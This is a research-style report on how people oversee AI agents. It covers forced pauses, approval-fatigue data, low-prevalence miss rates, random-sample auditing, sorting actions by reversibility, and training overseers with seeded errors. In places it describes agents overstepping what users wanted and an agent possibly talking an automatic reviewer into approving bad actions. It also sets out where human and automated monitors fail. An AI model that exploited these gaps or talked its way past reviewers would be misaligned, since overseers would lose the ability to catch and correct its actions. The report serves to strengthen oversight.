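Bo and colleagues recruited 400 people to answer difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Everyone answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had chosen the advice so that good and bad versions were about equally common. One group saw ordinary advice. The others saw advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with uncertain words highlighted, or advice that implied an answer without stating it. The results for the logic questions were:

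| Form of advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced over-reliance, but only the reminder significantly improved the ratio. That improvement was barely significant (*p* = 0.04), was one of many comparisons, and did not recur with the beans. None of the three changes significantly improved participants' accuracy.

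None of them was a waiting period either, but they show that extra time isn't necessarily useful. The reminder took participants hardly any longer than ordinary advice. In the bean task, people given implied answers spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, but their appropriate reliance did not significantly improve.

People can reject bad advice without checking it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, verifying it and relying on it, which studies often merge. They classify neither the meal experiment nor the one with the logic questions as a study of verification. Bo and colleagues had asked participants not to consult outside sources. These experiments therefore show how a pause affects people's use of advice, but not whether it would get an overseer to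 call the supplier.

### Answering before the AI does

Overseers who are made to wait may not spend the time thinking about the problem. If they have to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, any disagreement shows them where to look. For example, before opening an agent's proposal, an overseer could write down the amount from the delivery record and the account number from the protected supplier file. A different account number in the proposal would then stand out, however good the agent's explanation was. The overseer's answer has to come from evidence, because a guess wouldn't expose the discrepancy.

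The order in which people see information does seem to matter. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read both an AI summary of a product and user reviews of it. The summary influenced their opinions more when they read it first, while the reviews' influence didn't depend on the order. Buçinca and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made better decisions if they saw an AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves.

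But people who commit to an answer don't always stick to it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathologists moved from their own estimates towards an AI's when judging tissue samples. The usual measure is:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

A pathologist who first says 40 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight was 0.51, and the AI had more influence under time pressure. Moving halfway can be reasonable, because the average of two estimates is often better than either. But if the AI is badly wrong, an expert who started close to the truth ends up much further from it.

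People may move towards advice they doubt. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked options before and after seeing an AI's ranking. The further their first ranking was from the AI's, the further they tended to move towards it (a correlation of 0.40), although they also tended to rate its advice as less sound (−0.23). Some of the first correlation is unavoidable, since people who start further away have more room to move.

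An overseer whose answer differs from the agent's should therefore look for new evidence instead of just reconsidering. The choice is also more all-or-nothing than in these studies, because an overseer must either approve or reject an action such as a bank transfer to a criminal.

Deciding first is also least useful to people who have no idea of the answer. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) summarises an experiment he and colleagues published in 2025, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, which tested partial explanations that leave people to work out the rest. Participants engaged with the task when they felt able to reason about it themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation,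 but less than complete solutions did. Withholding information is therefore not always the best way to make people think, perhaps because a complete solution is easier to check.

### Giving people something to do during the pause

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that a forced pause withholds the AI's answer without giving any information about the alternatives. Some designs therefore add questions or evidence.

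*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to overseeing an agent. In it, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before the final review, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

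People who looked for assumptions missed errors least often, and those who considered changes missed them most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Participants still found the questions about changes more helpful.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend the questions about assumptions. But after they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the group asked those questions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback, which contradicts the unadjusted ranking. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the study only weakly supports adding either kind of question to an approval screen.

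*AI Watchdog* reports an experiment on professional decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among the 373 participants.

Showing the evidence before the answer may be more promising. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for food scientists who question a chatbot linked to a database of facts from over 155,000 papers. Before revealing the answer, the tool shows the facts the system retrieved, and users can trace them to their sources and correct the selection. In a study with six researchers, some inspected the evidence before seeing the answer and traced discrepancies back to it. With so few people and no comparison group, the study can't show how many more errors they caught.

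If a fact was missing from both the retrieved evidence and the researcher's own knowledge, the researcher had no way to verify the answer. An overseer who spends a day with the documents an agent has selected would face the same limit.

### When to hold an agent's action

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents that pause before consequential actions, present structured information to a person, and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. None of the experiments above tested such a hold on real actions, so advice on when to use one is an inference from how waits work. A simple estimate of the benefit is:

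average loss avoided = chance the action is wrong × chance the wait exposes the error × loss prevented

If the €18,400 payment has a 2 per cent chance of being fraudulent and a check catches 90 per cent of frauds, the check saves about €331 on average (0.02 × 0.9 × 18,400). The hold is worthwhile if the check and the delay cost less than that. If nobody checks anything, the chance of catching a well-hidden fraud is close to zero, and the company bears the cost of the delay for little benefit. If the supplier answers the phone at once, the overseer can release the payment without waiting for the day to end.

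A hold therefore suits an action that is hard to undo and can safely wait, such as a transfer to a new account or the deletion of old records. An overseer needs to know which actions these are. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools make the consequences and reversibility of an agent's actions clearer. The agent can do the reversible work in the meantime, such as preparing the transfer, so only the last step waits.

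The same hold does harm when an agent needs to act quickly. If an agent detects that someone has broken into a customer's account, waiting a day to lock it gives the intruder another day of access. It would be better to let the agent lock the account at once and have a person review the decision soon afterwards, since unlocking an account is easy.

Pausing to check an agent's work can save time. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's actions partway through a task cut completion time by 13.5 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. In a preliminary study for the same paper, people had disliked confirming only at the end, probably because a mistake in an early step can spoil everything after it. The pauses in the experiment lasted only as long as the person needed to check the work. A one-day hold could similarly end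 once the overseer records the phone number they called and the account the supplier gave, instead of after a full day.

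## How much checking can people keep up, and where should it go?

A call to a supplier takes a few minutes, but an agent can propose hundreds of actions a day. People who have to approve each action say yes to nearly all. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, which appear before the agent runs a command or changes a file. In August 2026, Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97 per cent.

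### What a 93 per cent approval rate can't prove

Anthropic links the high approval rate to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But careful people would also approve most requests if most were harmless, so identifying careless overseers requires measuring the miss rate, the share of bad requests they approve. If one request in 100 is bad, a perfect overseer approves 99 per cent of requests and misses none of the bad ones. An overseer who rejects 7 per cent of requests at random approves 93 per cent and misses 93 per cent of the bad ones.

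As people gain experience, they may also switch from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. According to Anthropic research summarised by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, new users let the agent run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time, and very experienced users over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. These figures don't show whether experienced users caught more errors.

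Anthropic's later experiment is stronger evidence of poor checking because it measured how often people missed a dangerous command. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

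The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers let through more than four in five dangerous commands at the start. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic reviewer that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

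Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They probably reject some plans because they have changed their minds rather than because the plan contains an error. Still, people evidently read some requests closely, so a company may get better checking from them by asking less often.

### Why people miss rare errors

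Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. Psychologists have studied this with *visual search*, in which people look through images for a target such as a weapon in a suitcase. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often saw the rare target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. They had 20 people search pictures of everyday objects for a tool, and let half of them take back their previous answer. Among those who could, most of the increase in misses for rare targets disappeared. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity mattered much in radiology, where doctors typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

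A later study suggests that it does. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1 per cent of cases. Six of the 14 participating radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

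| Search | Missed when half the images had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe's 2005 experiment | 7% | 30% (1% had a target) |
| Tools, no corrections | 10% | 31% (2%) |
| Tools, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% (2%) |
| Mammograms | 12% | 30% (about 1%) |

In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic. Cancer's frequency was not the only difference between the two settings, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Lack of motivation is an unlikely cause, because the radiologists did worse when they believed real patients were involved.

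*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. It found no reliable change in *d′*, which measures how well people tell targets from harmless images. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be exaggerated.

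Suppose, for example, that an overseer with a *d′* of 2 rejects 90 per cent of wrong outputs and 24 per cent of right ones. If the overseer becomes more reluctant to reject anything, with the same *d′*, those rates might fall to 70 and 7 per cent. Among 1,000 outputs with 10 wrong ones, the overseer would miss two more wrong outputs but raise about 165 fewer false alarms. This is a sensible trade if a miss does about as much harm as a false alarm, but not if it does 100 times as much.

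People's attention also wanders. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter in 1,420 displays and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of the letter's rarity on how often people missed it.

In a smartphone game about airport security, players spotted 92 per cent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players risked only their score, but an overseer looking for several kinds of agent error faces the same problem, because each kind is rarer than errors as a whole.

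Slowing people down does not reliably remedy the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which an enforced delay failed to eliminate it. In the paper's own experiments, planting extra targets among the real ones reduced misses, but mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones.

Reading an agent's request differs from searching a picture, so these miss rates won't carry over exactly. A procedure with a definite result may also suffer less from the shift. Two account numbers either match or differ, so the overseer has little room to demand stronger evidence of an error. The overseer can still skip the comparison or do it absent-mindedly, and none of these experiments tested such a procedure.

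### Does a more reliable agent make its overseer worse?

Researchers who study pilots and other operators of automated systems call a related problem *complacency*. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines it as monitoring an automated system less often than one should, with failures as a result. Checking a reliable system less often isn't complacent in itself, because the system may need less checking.

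Complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as novices. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people who performed the task by hand. It also reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of any failure. But making an agent less reliable wouldn't necessarily keep people alert. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that mind wandering didn't depend on how reliable the automation was.

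A better agent can be safer overall even if its overseer becomes less careful. Suppose an agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 actions and its overseer misses 20 per cent of them, so 10 get through. A new version makes only 5 errors, but the overseer has relaxed and misses 60 per cent, so 3 get through. The company is better off, but if it assumed the overseer still caught 80 per cent of errors, it would wrongly expect only 1 to get through.

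### The effort of checking AI-written code

Checking an agent can also be harder than it feels. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 novice computer science students read Java code with and without AI help while responding to signals, with slower reactions taken as a sign of greater mental effort. They reacted 11.2 per cent more slowly with the AI but did not report a heavier workload. Some skimmed the code or read the AI's explanation instead.

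Professional developers notice the effort of checking. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), one said, "I have to work harder, I feel like, with AI," because they were accountable for the result and had to read it line by line. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) adds that repeatedly asking an AI for a usable answer is also tiring. But *Beyond Productivity* (2026) cites a longer survey in which developers generally felt that coding assistants helped with their mental load. Perhaps the tools save effort in writing code but add effort in checking it.

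This research supports the view in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) that people can't inspect everything agents write and that requiring them to try would cause review fatigue, though none of it measured how many errors tired reviewers miss. The paper proposes that developers inspect evidence of trustworthiness instead of the raw output. This would save time, but if the agent supplies the evidence, reviewers would again be judging by cues.

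### What supervisors of a web agent noticed

Supervision can prevent harm even when people don't understand what is wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one *dark pattern* (a design that manipulates users, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data). Twenty-two people each used eight of the sites alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's web agent Operator using the other eight. They could pause the recording or skip the rest if they disagreed with the agent.

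People avoided the manipulation more often when supervising the agent than when alone on ten sites, and less often on two. On the other four, both rates were 100 per cent, which the paper's text seems to count as improvements. The largest gain was for the pre-ticked box, which people avoided 33 per cent of the time alone and 80 per cent when supervising. Operator often stopped to ask for confirmation on risky pages, so the agent's caution may explain some of the improvement. Only about 11 people saw each site in each condition.

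Yet participants reported not noticing the manipulation 66 per cent of the time when supervising the agent, compared with 59 per cent when working alone. Many supervisors looked only at what the agent had selected. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one participant said. Tang and colleagues call this *attentional tunnelling*. Supervisors often succeeded by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, but this works only if the harmful step looks unusual.

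When the agent explicitly asked for approval, for example before placing an order, participants almost always examined what it was doing. They also wanted to make hard-to-reverse decisions themselves, particularly about money, and leave routine steps to the agent. That split is a reasonable starting point for allocating an overseer's time.

### A time budget for 200 actions

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and a proper check of each takes five minutes. Checking them all would take nearly 17 hours. A company could hire more overseers, but each would still spend the day looking for rare errors.

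Now suppose that 10 of the actions are irreversible, such as payments to new accounts. The overseer checks each of these for ten minutes before it goes ahead, then spends five minutes on each of a random tenth of the other 190:

| Plan | Number of checks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every action, five minutes each | 200 | 16 h 40 min |
| Every action, one minute each | 200 | 3 h 20 min |
| Ten irreversible actions, ten minutes each | 10 | 1 h 40 min |
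| Random tenth of the other 190, five minutes each | 19 | 1 h 35 min |
| Irreversible actions and random sample together | 29 | 3 h 15 min |

The combined plan takes about as long as a one-minute look at everything. But a minute is too short to call a supplier or trace a refund, so a reviewer taking the quick look would mostly rely on cues. If a second person spent five minutes on each irreversible action, roughly the extra time that double-checking took in the nursing trial, the total would rise to just over four hours.

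Even 3.25 hours may be too much for someone with another job to do. If so, the company can shrink the sample, let the agent do less, or remove its access to whatever it could damage. For example, if the agent can't make payments, nobody has to check them. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, favours running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### What a random sample can catch

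Let *s* be the share of actions that the overseer checks, and *d* the probability that a check exposes a bad action. The chance of catching any particular bad action is then *s* × *d*, and the chance of missing it is 1 − *sd*. If there are *k* bad actions and the overseer's success with each is independent of the others, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − *sd*)*ᵏ*. So:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *sd*)*ᵏ*

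With a tenth of actions checked, checks that work 80 per cent of the time and 10 bad actions, this is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57 per cent. The result changes greatly with the number of bad actions:

| Share checked (*d* = 0.8) | 1 bad action | 5 bad actions | 10 bad actions | 30 bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 34% | 57% | 92% |
| 20% | 16% | 58% | 83% | 99% |
| 50% | 40% | 92% | 99% | Almost 100% |

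Checking a sample of an agent's actions can reveal that it keeps making mistakes, but it is a poor way to stop any single mistake. If the overseer checks the sample at the end of the day, the harm has already happened, and finding one bad action doesn't undo the others. Irreversible actions therefore need to be checked beforehand. For other actions, finding a mistake is useful only if someone then looks for similar cases and corrects them.

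A quick look at every action sometimes catches more than this sample would. Anthropic's testers blocked 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, compared with the 8 per cent that this sample would catch, but they blocked only 5 per cent after 50 prompts. An overseer with 190 routine actions would spend most of the day past that point. The comparison depends on the assumed 80 per cent, which a company would have to measure for its own checks.

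The formula also assumes that the sample is random and that the agent can't predict it. If the overseer always checks the first 19 actions of the day, they will never find errors made in the afternoon. Another assumption is that the check catches or misses each bad action independently, but bad actions often have one cause. Suppose all 10 bad actions are of the same kind, and the check always exposes 80 per cent of kinds and never exposes the others. The chance of catching at least one then falls to 52 per cent, and it can't exceed 80 per cent however many actions the overseer checks.

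One day of clean checks is weak evidence that errors are rare. If 5 per cent of actions were bad, 19 checks a day would still find nothing on about 38 per cent of days. If 1 per cent were bad, 20 clean days in a row, or 380 checks, would happen only about 2 per cent of the time, so after such a run even that error rate would be unlikely.

### Sorting actions by what they could damage

The plan depends on someone picking out the right 10 actions. Anthropic's automatic reviewer is a working example of how to sort them. Actions that only read or search files go ahead without review. So do edits to files inside the project, because programmers can restore earlier versions. Commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to an AI model with more than 20 rules about what to block, such as deleting stored data in bulk, sending internal data outside the company or switching off logging.

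For a study of real sessions, Anthropic also rated harm from 0 to 10. A fully reversible change to a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A company could use a similar scale to decide which actions an overseer must check beforehand. It could score potential damage and ease of reversal separately, because even a small action, such as sending an email, can be impossible to undo.

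Sorting is also a judgement, and it can be wrong. Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the reviewer let 17 per cent through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

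Checking gives much less protection against a bad irreversible action if the sorting misses it. Suppose 12 of the 200 actions are irreversible and the sorting finds only 10. If the other two are bad, the overseer has an 8 per cent chance of discovering each one instead of 80 per cent, and any discovery will come too late to stop it. Small actions can also add up. An agent that pays €18,400 in 20 instalments of €920 might stay below a limit that applies to single payments.

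A company can reduce these errors by sorting actions by facts it can check, such as whether an account is new, and by treating unfamiliar actions as irreversible until someone decides otherwise. It should also ignore the agent's description of the risk. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might talk it into a bad decision. The reviewer did worse when Anthropic also showed it the explanations and the results of the agent's actions. The overseer can also use the random sample to test the sorting, by checking whether each sampled action belonged in the irreversible group.

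### Cues should add checks, never cancel them

Overseers can still use cues to decide what to check beyond the minimum. The vague phrase from the earlier example appeared in 60 per cent of wrong outputs and 10 per cent of right ones. If 10 of the 190 reversible actions are bad, the phrase would appear in 6 bad actions and 18 good ones. Checking all 24, plus a random tenth of the remaining 166, would catch about 5 bad actions on average, while checking a random tenth of all 190 would catch fewer than one.

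The extra checks would take about 1 hour 50 minutes, so the company may have to limit their number. If the agent's developer trains the agent to stop using the phrase, the overseer wastes some of that time but is still protected by the random sample and the checks on irreversible actions.

Using cues to cancel checks removes that protection. If a clear explanation excuses an action from review, review can't catch a bad action that comes with a clear explanation. Overseers should be free to call the supplier when a routine payment feels wrong, but they should still have to call about a new bank account even when it feels fine.

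## How should overseers be trained and tested?

An overseer can know that a payment to a new bank account requires a phone call and still approve it without calling. Hospitals have also found that staff who know a procedure don't always carry it out, most visibly with a surgical checklist.

### What happened when Ontario adopted a surgical checklist

Surgical teams use the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist to confirm the patient's identity and operation, and to make sure that team members know each other. When eight hospitals around the world introduced it for a 2009 pilot study by Alex Haynes and colleagues, deaths and complications fell sharply, and thousands of hospitals took an interest.

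*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined what happened when a whole health system adopted surgical safety checklists. From July 2010, the province made hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist. The study compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals before the change with about 106,000 after it.

| | Before the checklist | After |
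|---|---|---|
| Pilot study: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Pilot study: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario: deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, so the checklist didn't halve deaths, though it may have helped a little.

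One explanation is that teams ticked items without doing them. After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial on the study. The province did not require team training. At a Dutch hospital that also made the checklist mandatory, teams fully completed it in only 39 per cent of operations, and the odds of death fell only for those patients. But teams may skip items in an emergency, when the patient is more likely to die anyway, so the Dutch figures can't show that completing the list saved lives.

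Another explanation is that the checklist never worked as well as the pilot suggested. The pilot hospitals knew that researchers were watching them, and surgery was becoming safer anyway. David Urbach and Justin Dimick argued this against Haynes and Atul Gawande in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). The one published randomised trial they knew of, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. The trial also left out patients whose teams hadn't followed the checklist.

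Haynes and Gawande replied that the Ontario study measured results too early and included many minor operations, where hardly anyone dies. Their reply is only partly convincing, because Urbach's team also found no significant change among patients who stayed in hospital, whose death rate fell from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent. Longer study periods gave similar results.

Haynes and Gawande's better evidence comes from places that supported the introduction of the surgical checklist. Surgical deaths fell by 39 per cent during a Scottish safety programme that emphasised the checklist, while patients who didn't have surgery saw no such improvement. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22 per cent at hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training, but not across the state as a whole. The hospitals that completed the programme might have improved without it. Haynes and Gawande accept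 this, but reply that motivated teams need tools too.

The dispute remains open. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviewed 25 studies and found inconsistent improvement. The Ontario data can't show whether the checklist was weak or teams carried it out badly, because the hospitals recorded whether a team had used the list but not how. A company that gives its overseers a checklist and records only the ticks would be equally unable to tell whether a poor result came from the list or from how the overseers used it.

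### Practising with an aid that fails

Training can also let people experience the failures they are supposed to catch. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) taught engineering students to run a simulated life support system for a spacecraft. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid's diagnosis by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

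The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For one group, the aid also gave no alert during two of the ten practice faults, and the students learned afterwards how many faults they had detected.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had met silent failures during practice, 18 per cent overlooked the tenth fault, compared with 80 per cent of those who had only heard the warning. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 18 and 22 per cent. The second group had probably learned from the first miss what the others had learned during practice.

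For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. Of the students, 74 per cent ordered the wrong repair, with hardly any difference between the groups. Experiencing silent failures had taught students to watch the system when the aid raised no alarm, but not to doubt its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which students who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm.

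The researchers analysed data from only 23 students, but the effect on the first silent failure was large. Similarly, an overseer who has practised only on an agent's false reports of success may read every report more carefully but never notice an invoice that the agent failed to process.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger experiment with 88 students and a similar simulation. Half of them met a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave everyone another wrong one:

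| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The overall difference was statistically significant, but nearly all of it came from the shorter sessions. The numbers are too small to establish whether the benefit lasted. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the aid fail kept checking more thoroughly, even after their trust in it had largely recovered. They opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent for the others. Those sessions lasted about two hours, but an overseer may go months without seeing an error.

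Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading needed to disprove it. Four of the five couldn't correctly report what they had just looked at, which Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Three, for example, remembered a normal flow of nitrogen when it had been much too low.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This fits the experiments if "prevent" means "eliminate", because encountering automation failures during training made some errors much rarer, but a few students in each trained group still made them.

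These students also had an easier task than most overseers. They could see the evidence with one click, and the researchers had taught them which readings to compare. Practice might help less when checking requires a phone call, since people then have more reason to skip the check.

### A theory of what people retain

How much people remember months later may depend on who did the checking during practice. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, October 2026) proposes a theory about this for practice in which a learner judges a claim while seeing an AI assistant's verdict, then reads a correct explanation from another source.

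Suppose the claim is that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, the only evidence is a trial with trained athletes, and the assistant judges that evidence insufficient. A learner who trusts the assistant can copy that verdict without checking who took part in the trial. According to the theory, people learn mainly from the checks they attempt themselves, and they learn the same amount from a check whatever prompted it.

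A trainer can prompt a check by asking something that the verdict doesn't answer, such as which change to the trial would alter the conclusion. Doubt about the assistant can also prompt one, but doubt based on a stated error rate fades as correct verdicts accumulate:

perceived reliability = (*κ* × stated reliability + verdicts seen to be right) ÷ (*κ* + all verdicts seen)

Here *κ* is the weight the learner gives the statement, measured in verdicts. If someone hears that an assistant is right 80 per cent of the time, gives this the weight of 5 verdicts and then sees 20 correct verdicts, perceived reliability rises to (4 + 20) ÷ 25, or 96 per cent. If the theory is right, a warning on the first day of a course would soon have little effect, while seeded errors would keep learners somewhat doubtful.

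Trattner simulated a test 90 days after practice. Learners who had to check scored a median of 5.8 percentage points higher than those who could copy from an assistant described as always right. The gain was 3.6 points for learners whose assistant made errors and 2.4 for those who were only told that it did.

These numbers follow from the theory's assumptions. Trattner collected no data, so they are not evidence about real people. Of the predictions about the direction of an effect, Trattner considers the riskiest to be that merely stating an error rate helps, because people in earlier experiments learned less from warnings than from failures. The theory also doesn't cover everyday oversight, where errors may go unnoticed and nobody supplies a correct explanation. For now, it is a reason to try exercises that trainees can't complete by copying the agent, but it doesn't show that they work.

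### A sample course

A course for people who oversee an invoice agent might have five parts:

| Part | Exercise | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Process invoices by hand, including refunds and changes of bank details | Indirect |
| Choosing a revealing test | Pick the check whose result would differ if the action were wrong | Indirect |
| Seeded errors with feedback | Review the agent's actions, then learn which were wrong and what would have shown it | Experiments with automated aids |
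| Varied error types | Mix wrong statements, omissions and harmful actions that the agent reports accurately | Experiments with automated aids, small samples |
| Later retests | Review new cases months later and whenever the company changes the model | Memory research for repeating the practice; reasoning for the new model |

Trainees start without the agent because they can't recognise a wrong refund until they know what a refund should do. Reichenbach's students spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test before they could take part. The benefit of encountering failures may therefore depend on already knowing how to do the task by hand. Trattner also cites research suggesting that novices gain little from errors unless someone explains them.

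In the second part, the trainer might show a payment to a new account and four possible checks: reread the email, ask the agent whether it is sure, ask the supplier whether it sent the invoice, or ask the supplier which account it uses. Only the last would expose the fraud. After several such questions, trainees have to come up with their own check, since real actions don't come with a list of options. The lateral reading courses showed that students can learn to look for outside evidence, but those trials didn't require anyone to design a test for an agent's action.

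The third part takes the most time. Trainees might review 40 actions, 10 of them wrong, over three weekly sessions. They get feedback on the correct actions as well as the wrong ones. The programmers in the hidden-defect study fixed more defects after seeing their first results, although practice alone may explain this.

The experiments with silent failures and wrong diagnoses are the main reason to vary the errors. For invoices, the trainer could plant a false account number, a misread amount, a duplicate bill and a bill that the agent never processed. According to research on mixed practice that Trattner cites, mixing these errors in each session, instead of covering one type at a time, should help trainees learn which check each case needs.

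Spreading practice over time helps people remember what they learn, but how long training helps varies greatly. Trattner cites studies in which school lessons and a podcast on judging medical claims still helped a year later, while the effects of other training against misinformation faded within weeks or months. A company could therefore retest overseers after three months and adjust the interval based on the results. It should also retest them when it introduces a new model, because the new model's errors may differ. No experiment described above tested this part of the course.

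Paired checking can wait until people are good at checking alone, because only experienced nurses clearly benefited from it in the medication trial.

### Which measures to trust

The final test should take place during ordinary work, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. In the practice sessions, a quarter of the actions were wrong, which keeps trainees alert. The company can plant a few wrong actions among real ones over several weeks, using software that blocks a planted payment even if the overseer approves it. It should tell overseers that it plants errors, but not when.

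The company can usefully track four things: misses for each type of seeded error, false alarms, review time for good and bad actions separately, and how often checks were independent. To measure independence, it can record whether the evidence came from outside the agent's account and whether a second overseer gave a verdict before seeing the first overseer's.

A few seeded errors are not enough to measure one overseer's detection rate precisely. If an overseer catches 8 of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 94 per cent. With 40 of 50, the range narrows to about 67 to 89 per cent. A company can therefore combine everyone's results to learn whether its course works long before it can rank individual overseers.

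Confidence is a poor substitute for these measures. In the hidden-defect study, programmers were usually confident in code that still had a defect. Counting completed steps can be just as misleading. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly perfect use of the checklist, and an audit of clicks would have passed the five students who opened every reading but followed the wrong diagnosis.

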